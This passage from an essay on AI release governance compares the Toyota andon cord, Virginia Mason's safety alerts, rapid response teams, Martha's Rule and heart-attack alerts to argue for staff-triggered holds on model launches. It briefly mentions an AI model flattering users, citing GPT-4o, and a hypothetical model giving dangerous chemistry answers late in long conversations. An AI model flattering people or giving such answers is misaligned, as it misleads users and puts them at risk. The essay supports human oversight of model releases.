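These figures show that staff, including people well outside the medical hierarchy, came to use the system, but not how many patients it protected. Reports could rise because of more danger, more willingness to report or a looser idea of what deserves an alert, and a hundredfold rise in four years is almost certainly due mostly to the last two. Virginia Mason has also reported a large fall in its liability insurance costs, but it was changing much else at the same time, and Furman and Caplan had no similar hospital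 without alerts to compare it with.

The alert system could not prevent mistakes that nobody noticed. In November 2004, two years after the alerts began, staff at Virginia Mason injected a patient, Mary McClinton, with a toxic antiseptic instead of a dye for medical imaging, and she died. Anyone in the room could have stopped the procedure, but both liquids were clear and nobody knew they had been confused. The remedy for such mistakes is to label the containers or keep the antiseptic off the table.

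The same seven questions that apply to AI developers bring out how much the hospital changed when it borrowed the cord.

| Question | Toyota's andon cord | Virginia Mason's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | Any worker on the line | Any member of staff |
| On what grounds? | Any problem, including a missing part or a need for help | A situation likely to harm a patient |
| What stops? | Nothing at first, then one segment of the line | The dangerous activity, sometimes one person's work |
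| Who reviews, and how fast? | A team leader, within about a minute | Hospital managers, mostly within a day |
| Who decides afterwards? | The team leader, or the fixed position if time runs out | The hospital's managers |
| What does it cost the person? | Little at Toyota, where pulling is routine | Reporting is a duty, but may mean reporting a colleague |
| What counts are public? | Occasional counts of pulls, few of stops | Reports by month and occupation, and processing time |

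### How far a model release resembles a car line

A car worker's problem is usually easy to see, whereas a fault in a model may be a matter of opinion. When one worker at Georgetown stopped over a seatbelt fitting that wouldn't screw in properly, the colleagues who gathered round soon saw why. Reviewers can confirm in an hour that the model answers Mira's chemistry questions, but they may need a chemist to judge whether the answers would help anyone, and two chemists might disagree.

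The larger difference is repair time. The cord is worthwhile because a team leader solves most problems within a minute. A model review may take days, and further training may take weeks. Under the simple rule for single faults, nobody should stop a release for that long.

But every user gets the same model, so a fault that survives the launch can turn up in any conversation, much as a broken tool spoils every later part. Kim's distinction therefore favours holding the release even when the repair is slow. The case for a hold is weaker when the company can undo the launch quickly. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody can take back published weights.

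Kim's warning about unreliable inspection also applies here. A single strange answer may be a fluke, and a company that held a release for each one would spend most of its time on delays. Repeating a test is much easier in software than on an assembly line, where a worker has to wait for another car. Mira asked the same question twenty times in an afternoon, and a duty reviewer can do the same before asking for a delay.

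AI developers could borrow the fixed position almost unchanged. A concern would start a review at once while launch preparations continued, and the release would wait only if the reviewers hadn't finished by the launch date. Suppose a staff member is equally likely to file on any of the last 20 days before a launch, and a review takes five days. Three-quarters of the reviews then end in time, and the average delay is about 15 hours instead of five days. Under the rule for when a review is worth the delay, a much smaller benefit would then be enough to justify one.

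The saving shrinks quickly as reviews get longer. Tripling the length of a review to 15 days would make the average delay nine times as long, at more than five and a half days. The saving also shrinks if staff get the final version late. If they have it for only six days before the launch, a five-day review causes an average delay of about two days, and a 15-day review causes one of 12 days. A developer could avoid much of this delay by finishing the model earlier and leaving some slack before the launch, which would serve the same purpose as Toyota's buffers, but managers racing competitors will want to cut that slack.

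Containing a problem can also keep holds short. Toyota's team leader doesn't have to fix a problem on the spot if the leader and the worker can keep it from doing harm, and Virginia Mason stops only the affected activity rather than the whole hospital. Mira's fault appears only late in long conversations, so the company could launch on time with a limit on conversation length and lift the limit once it has repaired the model.

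An AI developer would find it harder to copy how often Toyota's workers pull the cord. With 2,000 pulls a week, nobody stands out for pulling it, and workers and team leaders get constant practice. A developer may have only a handful of major launches a year, so a person who delays one will be known for it, and the reviewers may be using the procedure for the first time in months. The developer could make the signal more routine by letting staff also use it for smaller things, such as a new checkpoint, a change to a model's standing instructions or a minor update. Most of those reviews would end within an hour, and staff would already be used to requesting them before a major release.

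The company would still have to decide what happens when nobody answers. On a Toyota line that follows the 1992 procedure, the line stops if nobody has answered by the time the car reaches the fixed position. If a release worked the same way, and no reviewer had looked at Mira's transcripts by the morning of the launch, the launch would wait. If managers kept the review team too small, releases would be late, and the managers would notice that sooner than an unread message.

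## Hospital rapid response teams and Martha's Rule

Hospitals also rely on help arriving after a junior member of staff raises an alarm. Many now have a rapid response team that any nurse can call without asking the patient's own doctors. Researchers have tested these teams in a randomised trial, which is much stronger evidence than a count of pulled cords. The result was less encouraging than supporters had hoped.

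### From a chain of calls to a single call

Patients on general wards rarely collapse without warning. Their breathing, pulse or blood pressure often drifts out of the normal range hours beforehand. Traditionally, a nurse who notices this calls the most junior doctor on the patient's team. That doctor comes when free, examines the patient and may call a more senior doctor, who may ask the intensive care unit for help.

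The chain suits most problems, because the treating team knows the patient and the specialists can't see every patient. But anyone in it may be busy, inexperienced or reluctant to wake a superior. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, it is a hierarchy. If a nurse and two doctors each escalate 80% of the real emergencies that reach them, intensive care learns of only about half.

A rapid response team, which Australian hospitals call a medical emergency team, replaces the chain with one call. Its members are usually doctors and nurses trained in critical care, and they come to the bedside within minutes, whoever calls. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney started one of the first around 1990. Hospitals give staff a list of criteria for calling, which typically looks like this:

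- The patient's airway is in danger.
- The patient takes fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute.
- The pulse is below 40 or above 140.
- Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, is below 90.
- The patient suddenly becomes much less conscious, or has repeated or long seizures.
- A member of staff is seriously worried about the patient for any other reason.

The worry criterion lets a nurse call the rapid response team even when every measurement is normal. Nurses can often explain their worry when asked. In a systematic review of 18 studies of nurses' worry, Douw and colleagues (2015) sorted the signs that nurses described into ten groups, including agitation, a change in breathing, a recovery that was not going as expected, and a nurse's conviction that something was wrong.

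A call forces a review, but the patient's treatment continues while the team is on its way, so a needless call wastes the responders' time and does little other harm.

### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005), published in *The Lancet*, reports the main test of these teams. The investigators randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis of the same trial, describes its three phases. The researchers collected data for two months, spent four months teaching staff in the first group how to use the team, and then measured results for six months while the teams were working. The other hospitals kept their cardiac arrest teams, which respond once a patient's heart has stopped, and nobody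 publicised the study there.

The main outcome combined three events on general wards: cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. The researchers left out arrests and deaths among patients whom doctors had already decided not to resuscitate.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new team | Hospitals with the new team | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
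| Any of the three events | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

Staff in hospitals with the new team called for emergency help nearly three times as often as staff in hospitals without one, but their patients did not do significantly better. The combined rate of poor outcomes was 9% lower. If the teams had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear by chance almost two-thirds of the time.

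The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The hospitals admitted more than 740,000 patients during the study, but there were only 23 of them, and hospitals vary a great deal. The choice of outcome may also have hidden some of the benefit, because a team that arrives early may send a patient to intensive care sooner, and the trial counted that as a bad result. Such admissions were by far the most common of the three events.

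Staff also often failed to call the team. They called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a summary of the trial in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, gave this as one reason skilled, prompt teams had not changed the results. The figure probably understates how often staff called overall, because it leaves out any patients whom an early call kept out of intensive care.

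If a team prevents a third of bad outcomes among the patients it reaches, but reaches only 30% of those who need it, total bad outcomes fall by 10%, about the difference the trial found. Chance explains that difference just as well. But the trial tested the effect of a hospital giving staff the right to call, so its result is little evidence about patients for whom someone used that right in time.

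### Why other studies look more favourable

Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the MERIT trial when hospitals with and without a new rapid response team were counted together. If the researchers had studied only hospitals with the team, they might have credited it with an improvement that was partly happening everywhere. Most other studies have no such comparison group.

The best-known of these is *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* (2003), by Bellomo and colleagues. They counted 63 cardiac arrests among about 21,000 patients in the four months before a teaching hospital began preparing for its team, and 22 among a similar number once the team was working. That fall of almost two-thirds is hard to dismiss, but the first period ran from May to August, the Australian winter, and the second from November to February, when hospitals see fewer chest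 infections. The periods were also more than a year apart, so other things may have changed.

An earlier study, *Rates of in-hospital arrests, deaths and intensive care admissions* (Bristow, Hillman and colleagues, 2000), compared three hospitals over the same months, only one of which had a team. It found fewer unplanned intensive care admissions at that hospital, after adjusting for differences between patients, but no significant difference in cardiac arrests or total deaths. Because only one hospital had a team, other differences between the hospitals could explain either finding.

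Reviews that pool many studies share these weaknesses. In *Rapid Response Teams*, Chan and colleagues (2010) combined 18 studies covering about 1.3 million admissions. The rate of adult cardiac arrests outside intensive care was about a third lower with a team, but the rate of hospital deaths was not significantly lower. This may be partly because teams often prompt a decision not to resuscitate a dying patient, and staff then don't record the death as a cardiac arrest.

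*Rapid response systems* (Maharaj and colleagues, 2015) pooled 29 studies and found about 13% fewer adult deaths. A stricter Cochrane review by McGaughey and colleagues (2021) included only 11 studies, four of them randomised, and concluded with low certainty that such systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths. Whether the systems appear to reduce deaths therefore depends heavily on how much weight a reviewer gives to studies without a comparison group.

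Some of the better results may be real, because staff in those hospitals called the team more often. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower mortality at one hospital, where staff called the team 48.7 times per 1,000 surgical patients, compared with 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. Patients recovering from major surgery are sicker than average, which explains part of the gap. But that hospital had also spent 12 months preparing its staff, three times as long as the MERIT hospitals.

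How long a team has been in place also seems to matter. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (Tobin and Santamaria, 2012) used government records from Melbourne hospitals and found lower mortality once teams had been working for two years. MERIT measured results in the first six months, when many nurses would never have called the team. But hospitals also change in other ways over two years, and these records can't fully separate those changes from the team's effect.

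*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, a reanalysis of the MERIT data, found fewer serious events in hospitals where early calls made up a larger share of all emergency calls. This may not mean that early calling prevented those events, because the analysis defined early calls as those not associated with a cardiac arrest or death. A hospital with fewer arrests for any reason would therefore have a larger share of early calls, even if its staff were no quicker to ask for help.

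### Why staff who may call don't

Jones, Baldwin and colleagues (2006) surveyed 351 ward nurses for *Nurses' attitudes to a medical emergency team service in a teaching hospital*. The nurses liked the team, and 91% thought it prevented cardiac arrests. But 72% said they would call the doctor covering the ward before calling the team for a sick patient, although the hospital's rules did not require this. If they couldn't reach the doctor, 81% said they would call the team.

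Only 62% of the nurses said they would call for a patient who met the criteria but didn't look unwell, and 56% said they would call if they were worried about a patient with normal vital signs. So a large minority wanted both abnormal vital signs and their own worry before they called, although the rules treated either one as enough.

Few nurses gave fear as a reason for not calling the team. Only 2% said they held back because someone might criticise their care, and 10% because someone might say the patient wasn't sick enough. People may not recognise fear as their reason, or may not want to put it on a questionnaire. The hospital's team had also been running for several years, so nurses there had seen how responders treated people who called.

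In *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (2012), Shearer and colleagues surveyed patients in four Melbourne teaching hospitals and found that about 4% were physically unstable. Staff did not respond appropriately to 42% of those patients. Ignorance was not the main reason, since 69% of the staff recognised that the patient met the criteria and 76% were quite or very concerned. In interviews, 91 staff gave mostly social explanations. They followed unwritten local rules about whom to ask first and when a problem was serious enough to take outside the ward.

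Many of these nurses and doctors didn't call the team, even though they had seen the danger, knew the rule and cared about the patient. Calling the team can look like an accusation that the treating doctors have failed. A nurse who works with those doctors every day may find it easier to ring one of them again.

Clearer criteria can lead staff to call more often. DeVita and colleagues (2004), in *Use of medical emergency team responses to reduce hospital cardiopulmonary arrests*, studied a Pittsburgh hospital that introduced objective criteria for calling its existing team. Calls rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 admissions, and cardiac arrests fell from 6.5 to 5.4 per 1,000, though this was another before-and-after comparison. A nurse who calls because a pulse has reached 145 is following instructions, and so has less to justify than one who calls on judgement alone.

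Practice and simplicity probably also help. The hospital that prepared its staff for a year had far more calls than the MERIT hospitals. Wired-Gov's *Implementing Martha's Rule*, a first-person account of work on escalation in England, describes staff feeling less able to use a complicated process.

### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle in 2021. She developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at King's College Hospital in London. Her family told staff she was getting worse, but the staff did not act on their concerns, and she died. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, then campaigned for a way to bypass a treating team that isn't listening.

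NHS England's guide *Martha's Rule* sets out the scheme's three parts. Staff must ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers. Any member of staff who thinks colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can at any time ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can do the same by calling a number that the hospital advertises on its wards.

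NHS England distinguishes Martha's Rule from a right to a second opinion, although some news reports describe the rule as one. A second opinion concerns a diagnosis or treatment plan, whereas Martha's Rule brings an urgent review because a patient may be getting worse now. The scheme's six core standards, as listed in Hill Dickinson's *The implementation of Martha’s Rule*, include timely reviews by clinicians who are suitably skilled and independent.

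NHS England began with 143 hospital sites in May 2024 and extended the scheme in April 2025 to all remaining sites that provide acute inpatient care. The standard NHS contract now requires hospital trusts to have all three parts in place by the end of March 2027. Emergency departments will follow by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). Seven trusts first tried the scheme in emergency departments without extra clinical staff and received 69 calls between September and March, fewer than two per trust each month.

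### Who calls, and what happens next

From September 2024 to May 2026, hospitals received 16,160 calls. By the end of July the total had passed 19,000, including a record 1,678 that month, but NHS England's more detailed results run only to May.

About 31% of the calls (4,986) concerned an acutely deteriorating patient. Of these, 2,965 (about 18% of all calls) led to a change in treatment, including 664 (4% of all calls) that led to a transfer to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care.

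Most of the other calls still uncovered a problem. Reviewers dealt with 4,208 clinical concerns, such as delayed medicines or tests, and 4,107 problems with communication or discharge plans. A company that counted every concern outside its safety criteria as a false alarm would miss such benefits.

The scheme can also attract complaints that belong elsewhere. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a hospital that had run a similar service for six years. The service used to receive five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a patient's condition or care. As awareness of Martha's Rule grew, more people rang about waiting times and other grievances. The nurse wants the health service to provide separate routes for these complaints and to support the staff who take difficult calls.

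NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down an earlier total of 13,481 calls by who made them.

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Calls from staff were twice as likely as calls from families to identify deterioration, yet families and patients together made almost three-quarters of the calls that did. If only staff could have called, hospitals would have avoided 8,361 calls that did not identify deterioration but might have lost 3,183 that did, although nurses would presumably have made some of those calls instead. These figures are a reason not to define a "qualified" person too narrowly, because relatives with no medical training often notice a change first.

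Staff seldom use the line. In March 2026 they made 156 calls across 216 reporting sites, fewer than one per site. This could mean that colleagues usually respond to an ordinary request, or that nurses are as reluctant to bypass doctors as the nurses in Melbourne were. The total alone doesn't show which. Martha's parents took the staff calls as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge affect hospital care every day. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) presents the same calls as an encouraging sign.

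Hospitals also calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score should prompt a review. These scores can be used as a rough check on the worry that prompts calls. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. The score was too low to prompt a review in 1,816 of these cases, but 69% of those calls still led to a transfer or another change in treatment, compared with 82% of calls where the score was high enough.

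Those 439 calls with a high score are also troubling. Objective criteria only work if someone acts on them, and in these cases someone still felt the need to ring a separate team even though the ordinary rules should already have brought help.

### What the figures can't establish without a comparison

NHS England says early evidence suggests the scheme is saving lives. That is plausible, but its figures cover only what happened after someone called. Without the call, the treating team might have ordered the same scan an hour later, and some patients who moved to intensive care might have recovered on the ward. The figures also leave out patients who deteriorated without anyone calling, so they don't show what share of deteriorating patients the scheme missed. NHS England urges caution and publishes the data as management information, not as a statistical comparison of ways to escalate a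 concern.

*Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, introduces an independent evaluation that includes a study of three hospital trusts, a public survey and a review of earlier evidence. Patients, families and staff felt that the rule gave their concerns more weight. But only 32% of the 2,047 people surveyed had heard of it, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. Older adults, people with disabilities and those who struggle with English may be among the patients who need the rule's phone line most and find it hardest to use.

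Researchers could have learned more from the staggered start. The first 143 sites had the rule about a year before the rest, so changes in deaths and cardiac arrests there could be compared with changes at hospitals still waiting. But the first sites had volunteered, and hospitals keen to join may have been improving anyway. Assigning the early places at random would have removed that doubt with little extra effort.

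A larger evaluation is under way. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* describes plans to analyse data from all the acute hospitals using the rule and to study how different ways of running it affect deterioration, intensive care admissions and deaths. Because every hospital is adopting the rule, it will be easier to compare versions of it than to find out what would have happened without it.

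### Criteria, responders and silence before a model release

The seven questions show how the two hospital schemes differ from a hold on a model.

| Question | Rapid response team | Martha's Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | Any member of staff | Staff, patients, families and carers |
| On what grounds? | Set vital signs, or serious worry | Worry that a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding |
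| What stops? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who reviews, and how fast? | A critical care team, within minutes | Clinicians from a different team, urgently |
| Who decides afterwards? | The team can treat at once, usually with the patient's own doctors | The reviewers can advise, or arrange treatment or a transfer |
| What does it cost the person? | Possible friction with the treating doctors | Possible friction with the treating team |
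| What counts are public? | Mostly figures from research studies | Monthly calls, callers and outcomes |

Like hospitals, an AI developer could accept both set criteria and staff worry as grounds for a review. The criteria might include that the model has had further training since its safety tests, or that it gives a dangerous answer in at least three of twenty attempts. Mira's case meets both criteria, so she could file without arguing that her judgement was better than the safety group's.

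The worry criterion would cover problems nobody has thought to measure, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. The reviewers could collect the signs behind past worries, as Douw and colleagues did with nurses, and list them on the form to make vague unease easier to report. These might include praise for bad ideas or a sudden change of tone. Testers could tick any sign they recognised, and could still file the form if they recognised none.

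Some criteria can trigger a review without a person acting on them. A nurse has to notice a high pulse and then decide to call, and the Melbourne study found that people often notice the problem but don't call. Software could compare the version a company is about to launch with the version it tested and request a review whenever they differ. Staff would then only need to report what software can't detect.

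In both schemes, the responders come from outside the treating team and must respond when called. Mira's equivalent of the covering doctor is her manager, and most people in her position would probably go to the manager first. That is reasonable if the manager acts quickly, but dangerous if the manager says the filter "probably" covers the problem and Mira feels it would be disloyal to ask anyone else. A developer could tell staff that they may file a review request at the same time as they speak to a manager, and have the reviewers explain to the launch team that a request is not a complaint about them.

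Staff may stay silent more often at an AI company than in a hospital. Nurses hold back even though a call delays nothing and a patient may be dying in front of them. An engineer who forces a review delays colleagues' work over a harm that strangers might suffer later. If 30% of the people in Mira's position filed, and reviewers found 70% of faults, the rule would catch 21% of the faults that a single person had noticed. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 30%, while doubling the share of people who file would raise it to 42%.

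Those percentages are borrowed or invented. A developer would need its own, but it has too few launches to get them from a trial like MERIT. After each harmful problem that reached the public, it could instead ask everyone who had used the model before release whether they had seen any sign of the problem and whether they had requested a review. If several had seen it and none had requested a review, hiring more reviewers would not have caught it.

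## Heart attack alerts that no longer wait for a cardiologist

Rapid response teams have trouble getting staff to call them. In emergency heart care, staff call the team readily, but some of the calls turn out to be needless. Here too, many hospitals have dropped an approval step, so staff no longer wait for a cardiologist to call the team, and researchers have measured the benefits and drawbacks.

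In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart, and the muscle beyond it begins to die. Doctors call this a STEMI, after the raised ST segment it produces on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They treat it in a catheterisation laboratory, where a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries, injects dye to show the blockage on X-ray images (an angiogram), and opens it with a small balloon. The laboratory team usually goes home at night, so somebody has to decide whether an ECG justifies calling the team back.

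### When the cardiologist had to agree

*Cardiac Cath Lab Activation by the Emergency Physician Without Prior Consultation* (Jacoby, Axelband and colleagues, 2005) describes a change at a community teaching hospital. Emergency doctors there used to phone the cardiologist on call, who often asked for a faxed copy of the ECG or came in to examine the patient before calling the catheterization team. In November 2003 the hospital told its emergency doctors to call the team themselves. The time from a patient's arrival to the opening of the artery, known as door-to-balloon time, fell from 118 minutes to 89.

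That comparison covers only 20 patients before the change and 24 after it. The hospital introduced other improvements too, although Jacoby and colleagues thought this one mattered most. The hospital also exempted some patients from the new rule, including those over 80 and those with dementia or earlier bypass surgery.

In a much larger study, *Strategies for Reducing the Door-to-Balloon Time in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2006), Bradley and colleagues asked 365 American hospitals which of 28 practices they used, then compared the answers with government data on how fast each hospital treated its patients. Six practices were associated with faster treatment.

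| Practice | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|
| The hospital expects the team within 20 minutes of a call, not more than 30 | 19.3 |
| The emergency department calls the team while the patient is still on the way | 15.4 |
| A cardiologist is always on site | 14.6 |
| One call to a central operator alerts the whole team | 13.8 |
| Staff get prompt feedback on their times | 8.6 |
| Emergency doctors call the team themselves | 8.2 |

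Raising the alert without waiting for a cardiologist saved the least time of the six practices. Getting the team in quickly saved more than twice as much, and keeping a cardiologist in the building nearly twice as much. Hospitals with one good practice probably differ from the rest in other ways, so we can't tell from a survey whether any of these practices caused the saving. But an AI developer that let any staff member force a review and had no reviewers on call would be copying the practice linked to the smallest saving.

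Few hospitals worked this way at first. *Contemporary evidence* reports a survey of 797 hospitals that had joined a national campaign for faster treatment by June 2007. Only 30% used at least four of five recommended practices, and 9% used none. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a 2025 review, lists calling the team without consulting a cardiologist as a key part of standard procedure. It reports that the typical American door-to-balloon time has fallen from 94 minutes in 2005 to under 60 now.

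However, *The impact of door-to-electrocardiogram time on door-to-balloon time* cites evidence that once door-to-balloon time was below 90 minutes, cutting it further did not reduce deaths. A hospital that is already that fast therefore has less reason to accept false alarms to save another eight minutes.

### How often emergency doctors are wrong

Larson and colleagues (2007) measured false alarms at 30 community and rural hospitals that sent patients to a heart centre in Minnesota. Karpman explains in *Frequency of False Positive Cardiac Catheterizations in STEMI Patients* that the emergency doctor decided whether to alert the centre and faxed the ECG to a cardiologist first only when unsure.

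Between 2003 and 2006, 1,335 of these patients had an angiogram, and 187 of them (14%) had no blocked artery that could explain the attack. The share is lower under stricter definitions of a false alarm. No significant artery disease was found in 9.5%, and 9.2% had neither a blocked artery nor chemical signs of heart damage in their blood.

BestBETs, which summarises medical evidence, reports that blood tests showed heart damage in 64 of the 187 cases, about a third, so something was wrong with these patients even though the team had no artery to open. Of the patients without a blocked artery, 2.7% died within 30 days, compared with 4.6% of those with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

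McCabe, Armstrong and colleagues (2012) found a much higher rate in *Prevalence and factors associated with false-positive ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction diagnoses*, judging 146 of 411 alerts (36%) from emergency doctors at two hospitals to be false. Their count included patients who never had an angiogram, if other evidence pointed away from a heart attack. That explains only part of the gap, because Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* reports that 29% of the patients who did have an angiogram had no artery to treat.

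*Rates of cardiac catheterization cancelation for ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction after activation* (2012), by Garvey and colleagues, has the largest count, covering 3,973 alerts at 14 North Carolina hospitals over about a year. The researchers classed 15% as inappropriate, mostly because someone reread the ECG and disagreed with the first reading. But only 2,598 patients had the emergency procedure to open an artery, so 35% of the alerts called in a team that did not perform it.

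| Study | What counts as a false alarm | Share of alerts or patients |
|---|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues | No blocked artery and no blood signs of heart damage | 9.2% |
| Larson and colleagues | No blocked artery | 14% |
| Garvey and colleagues | ECG reread, or patient unsuitable | 15% |
| Garvey and colleagues | No emergency procedure to open an artery | 35% |
| McCabe and colleagues | No blocked artery, or other evidence against a heart attack | 36% |

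McCabe and colleagues point out that nobody knows the outcome when the patient arrives, so a false alarm is "not necessarily unwarranted". They consider some false alarms essential because doctors who called the team only when certain would miss real heart attacks.

Even at the highest of these rates, almost two alerts in three are right, compared with only one trigger in five in the earlier example of 20 people watching for bad releases. Heart attacks are no more common among the patients than bad releases were in that example. *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform on False Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory* (Gibson, Al Kindi and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 5% of people who arrive with chest pain are having a STEMI. The emergency doctor does better because an ECG sorts patients quickly and fairly well before anyone calls the team, while staff who worry about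 a model rarely have a test that good.

### Ambulance crews and a second look

Hospitals later let ambulance crews call the team, so it could assemble while the patient was on the way. *Using EMS Dispatch to Trigger STEMI Alerts Decreases Door-to-Balloon Times* cites a review that found 18 studies of this practice, all of which linked it to faster treatment.

Crews also raise more false alarms. In North Carolina, hospitals cancelled 6% of alerts after rereading a crew's ECG and 4.6% after rereading an emergency doctor's. Both percentages appear to be shares of all alerts, and crews raised only 29% of those. As shares of each group's own alerts, the rates are about 21% for crews and 6.5% for emergency doctors. The American College of Cardiology (2011) therefore understated the difference when it described the crews' rate as slightly higher in a summary of the study.

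Many health systems have responded by keeping the power in place and adding a quick check. *Mixed-Methods Investigation of Rural Emergency Medical Services ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction Time* describes eight rural ambulance services in North Carolina whose crews can all call the team. An emergency doctor or cardiologist can then cancel the call after looking at the ECG the crew transmits from the ambulance. *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a 2026 review, reports that alerts are more often right when a specialist reads the ECG remotely than when the crew reads it alone. In *Prehospital STEMI Referral Systems and Sex-Related Bias in Canada*, a survey of 17 heart centres, 59% relied on a doctor to oversee ambulance alerts as they came in.

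Clearer criteria also help. *The Effect of Implementation of the American Heart Association Mission Lifeline PreAct* (Tolles, Bosson and colleagues, 2020) compared patients at five hospitals before and after Los Angeles County introduced a new protocol for ambulance alerts in 2015. Hospitals called the team for 67% of suspected cases before the change and 49% after. The share of those calls that led to a procedure or bypass surgery rose from 38% to 49%, and treatment took no longer on average.

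Those figures imply that about 25% of all suspected cases led to an alert and then treatment before the change, compared with about 24% afterward. The protocol therefore seems to have removed mostly needless calls, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out a few more misses. *Evaluation of a regional ST-elevation myocardial infarction primary percutaneous coronary intervention program* also attributes a difference in false alarms between two Canadian ambulance services to the guidelines they used. A high false-alarm rate may therefore come from the instructions, in which case replacing the callers wouldn't fix it.

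### The heart attacks behind cancelled alerts

Anyone who can cancel a heart attack alert might cancel one that was correct. In *Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) looked for these mistakes around Girona in Spain. Whoever sees the patient first there raises an alert and uploads the ECG to a shared platform. A cardiologist typically begins to assess the alert within five minutes of the ECG. The two try to agree on what to do, and if they can't, the cardiologist who would perform the procedure decides.

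Doctors cancelled 707 of the 2,259 alerts between 2022 and 2024. Herrera and colleagues excluded 42 that were plainly mistaken and followed the other 665 patients. In 28 of them (4.2%), a later angiogram showed a freshly blocked artery. For each missed blockage, doctors had cancelled about 23 alerts for patients with no known blockage. Three of the 28 patients died in hospital (10.7%), compared with 7.7% of the other patients whose alerts were cancelled. Whether cancelling was worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay did, and 28 patients are too few to tell.

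The true number of misses may be higher, because only 36% of the patients whose alerts were cancelled had an angiogram. Two earlier studies that Herrera and colleagues cite put the share at 10% and 13%. None of these figures includes patients for whom nobody raised an alert. An AI developer would undercount its misses in the same way if it rechecked only the dismissed concerns that still looked worrying.

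Gibson and colleagues studied a hospital that went back to requiring a cardiologist's approval. Until September 2021, either an emergency doctor or a cardiologist could call the team at the McGill University Health Centre in Montreal. The hospital then introduced an app that sends the ECG and the patient's details to the cardiologist, who alone now decides whether to call the team. The share of out-of-hours alerts that brought the team to the hospital needlessly fell from 8.7% to 4.4%. False alarms fell from 10.2% to 7%, but that could be chance.

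Much of the saving came from cancelling sooner, before staff had set off. Gibson and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the app from the effect of giving the decision back to the cardiologist. They found no case where the new procedure had delayed treatment of a heart attack, but they had no data on patients for whom nobody requested the team.

Treatment at McGill also became faster after the app was introduced, according to earlier work that Gibson and colleagues cite. This weakens the original case against the gatekeeper, which was based on the use of phone calls and faxes. If a gatekeeper's only problem is slow or incomplete information, better information may be enough to fix it. But at an AI developer, the executive who decides is also held responsible for a late launch, a conflict of interest that a cardiologist deciding whether to treat a blocked artery doesn't have.

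The consequences of a false alarm are mostly modest. They include overtime, postponed procedures for other patients, and the small risks of an angiogram for someone who didn't need one. At McGill, needless journeys fell from about two a month to about one. Gibson and colleagues did not estimate what these journeys cost or compare them with the harm of a missed heart attack.

### Review fatigue

A false alarm can also make people less careful with the next one. *Peculiarities and Consequences of Different Angiographic Patterns of STEMI Patients* reports that the team came in for 2,035 patients, of whom 412 had an angiogram and no further treatment. It says that a cardiologist woken at two in the morning for such a patient is both relieved that the case is easy and upset at the call. Gibson and colleagues listed staff fatigue among the harms of needless calls but did not measure it.

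Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that might interact badly with another or trigger an allergy. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many overrides were sensible, because the doctor already knew about the risk or the warning didn't apply. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless warnings a day may also dismiss a useful one.

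The number of warnings matters as well as their quality. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten people responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were genuine, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most of the real ones too.

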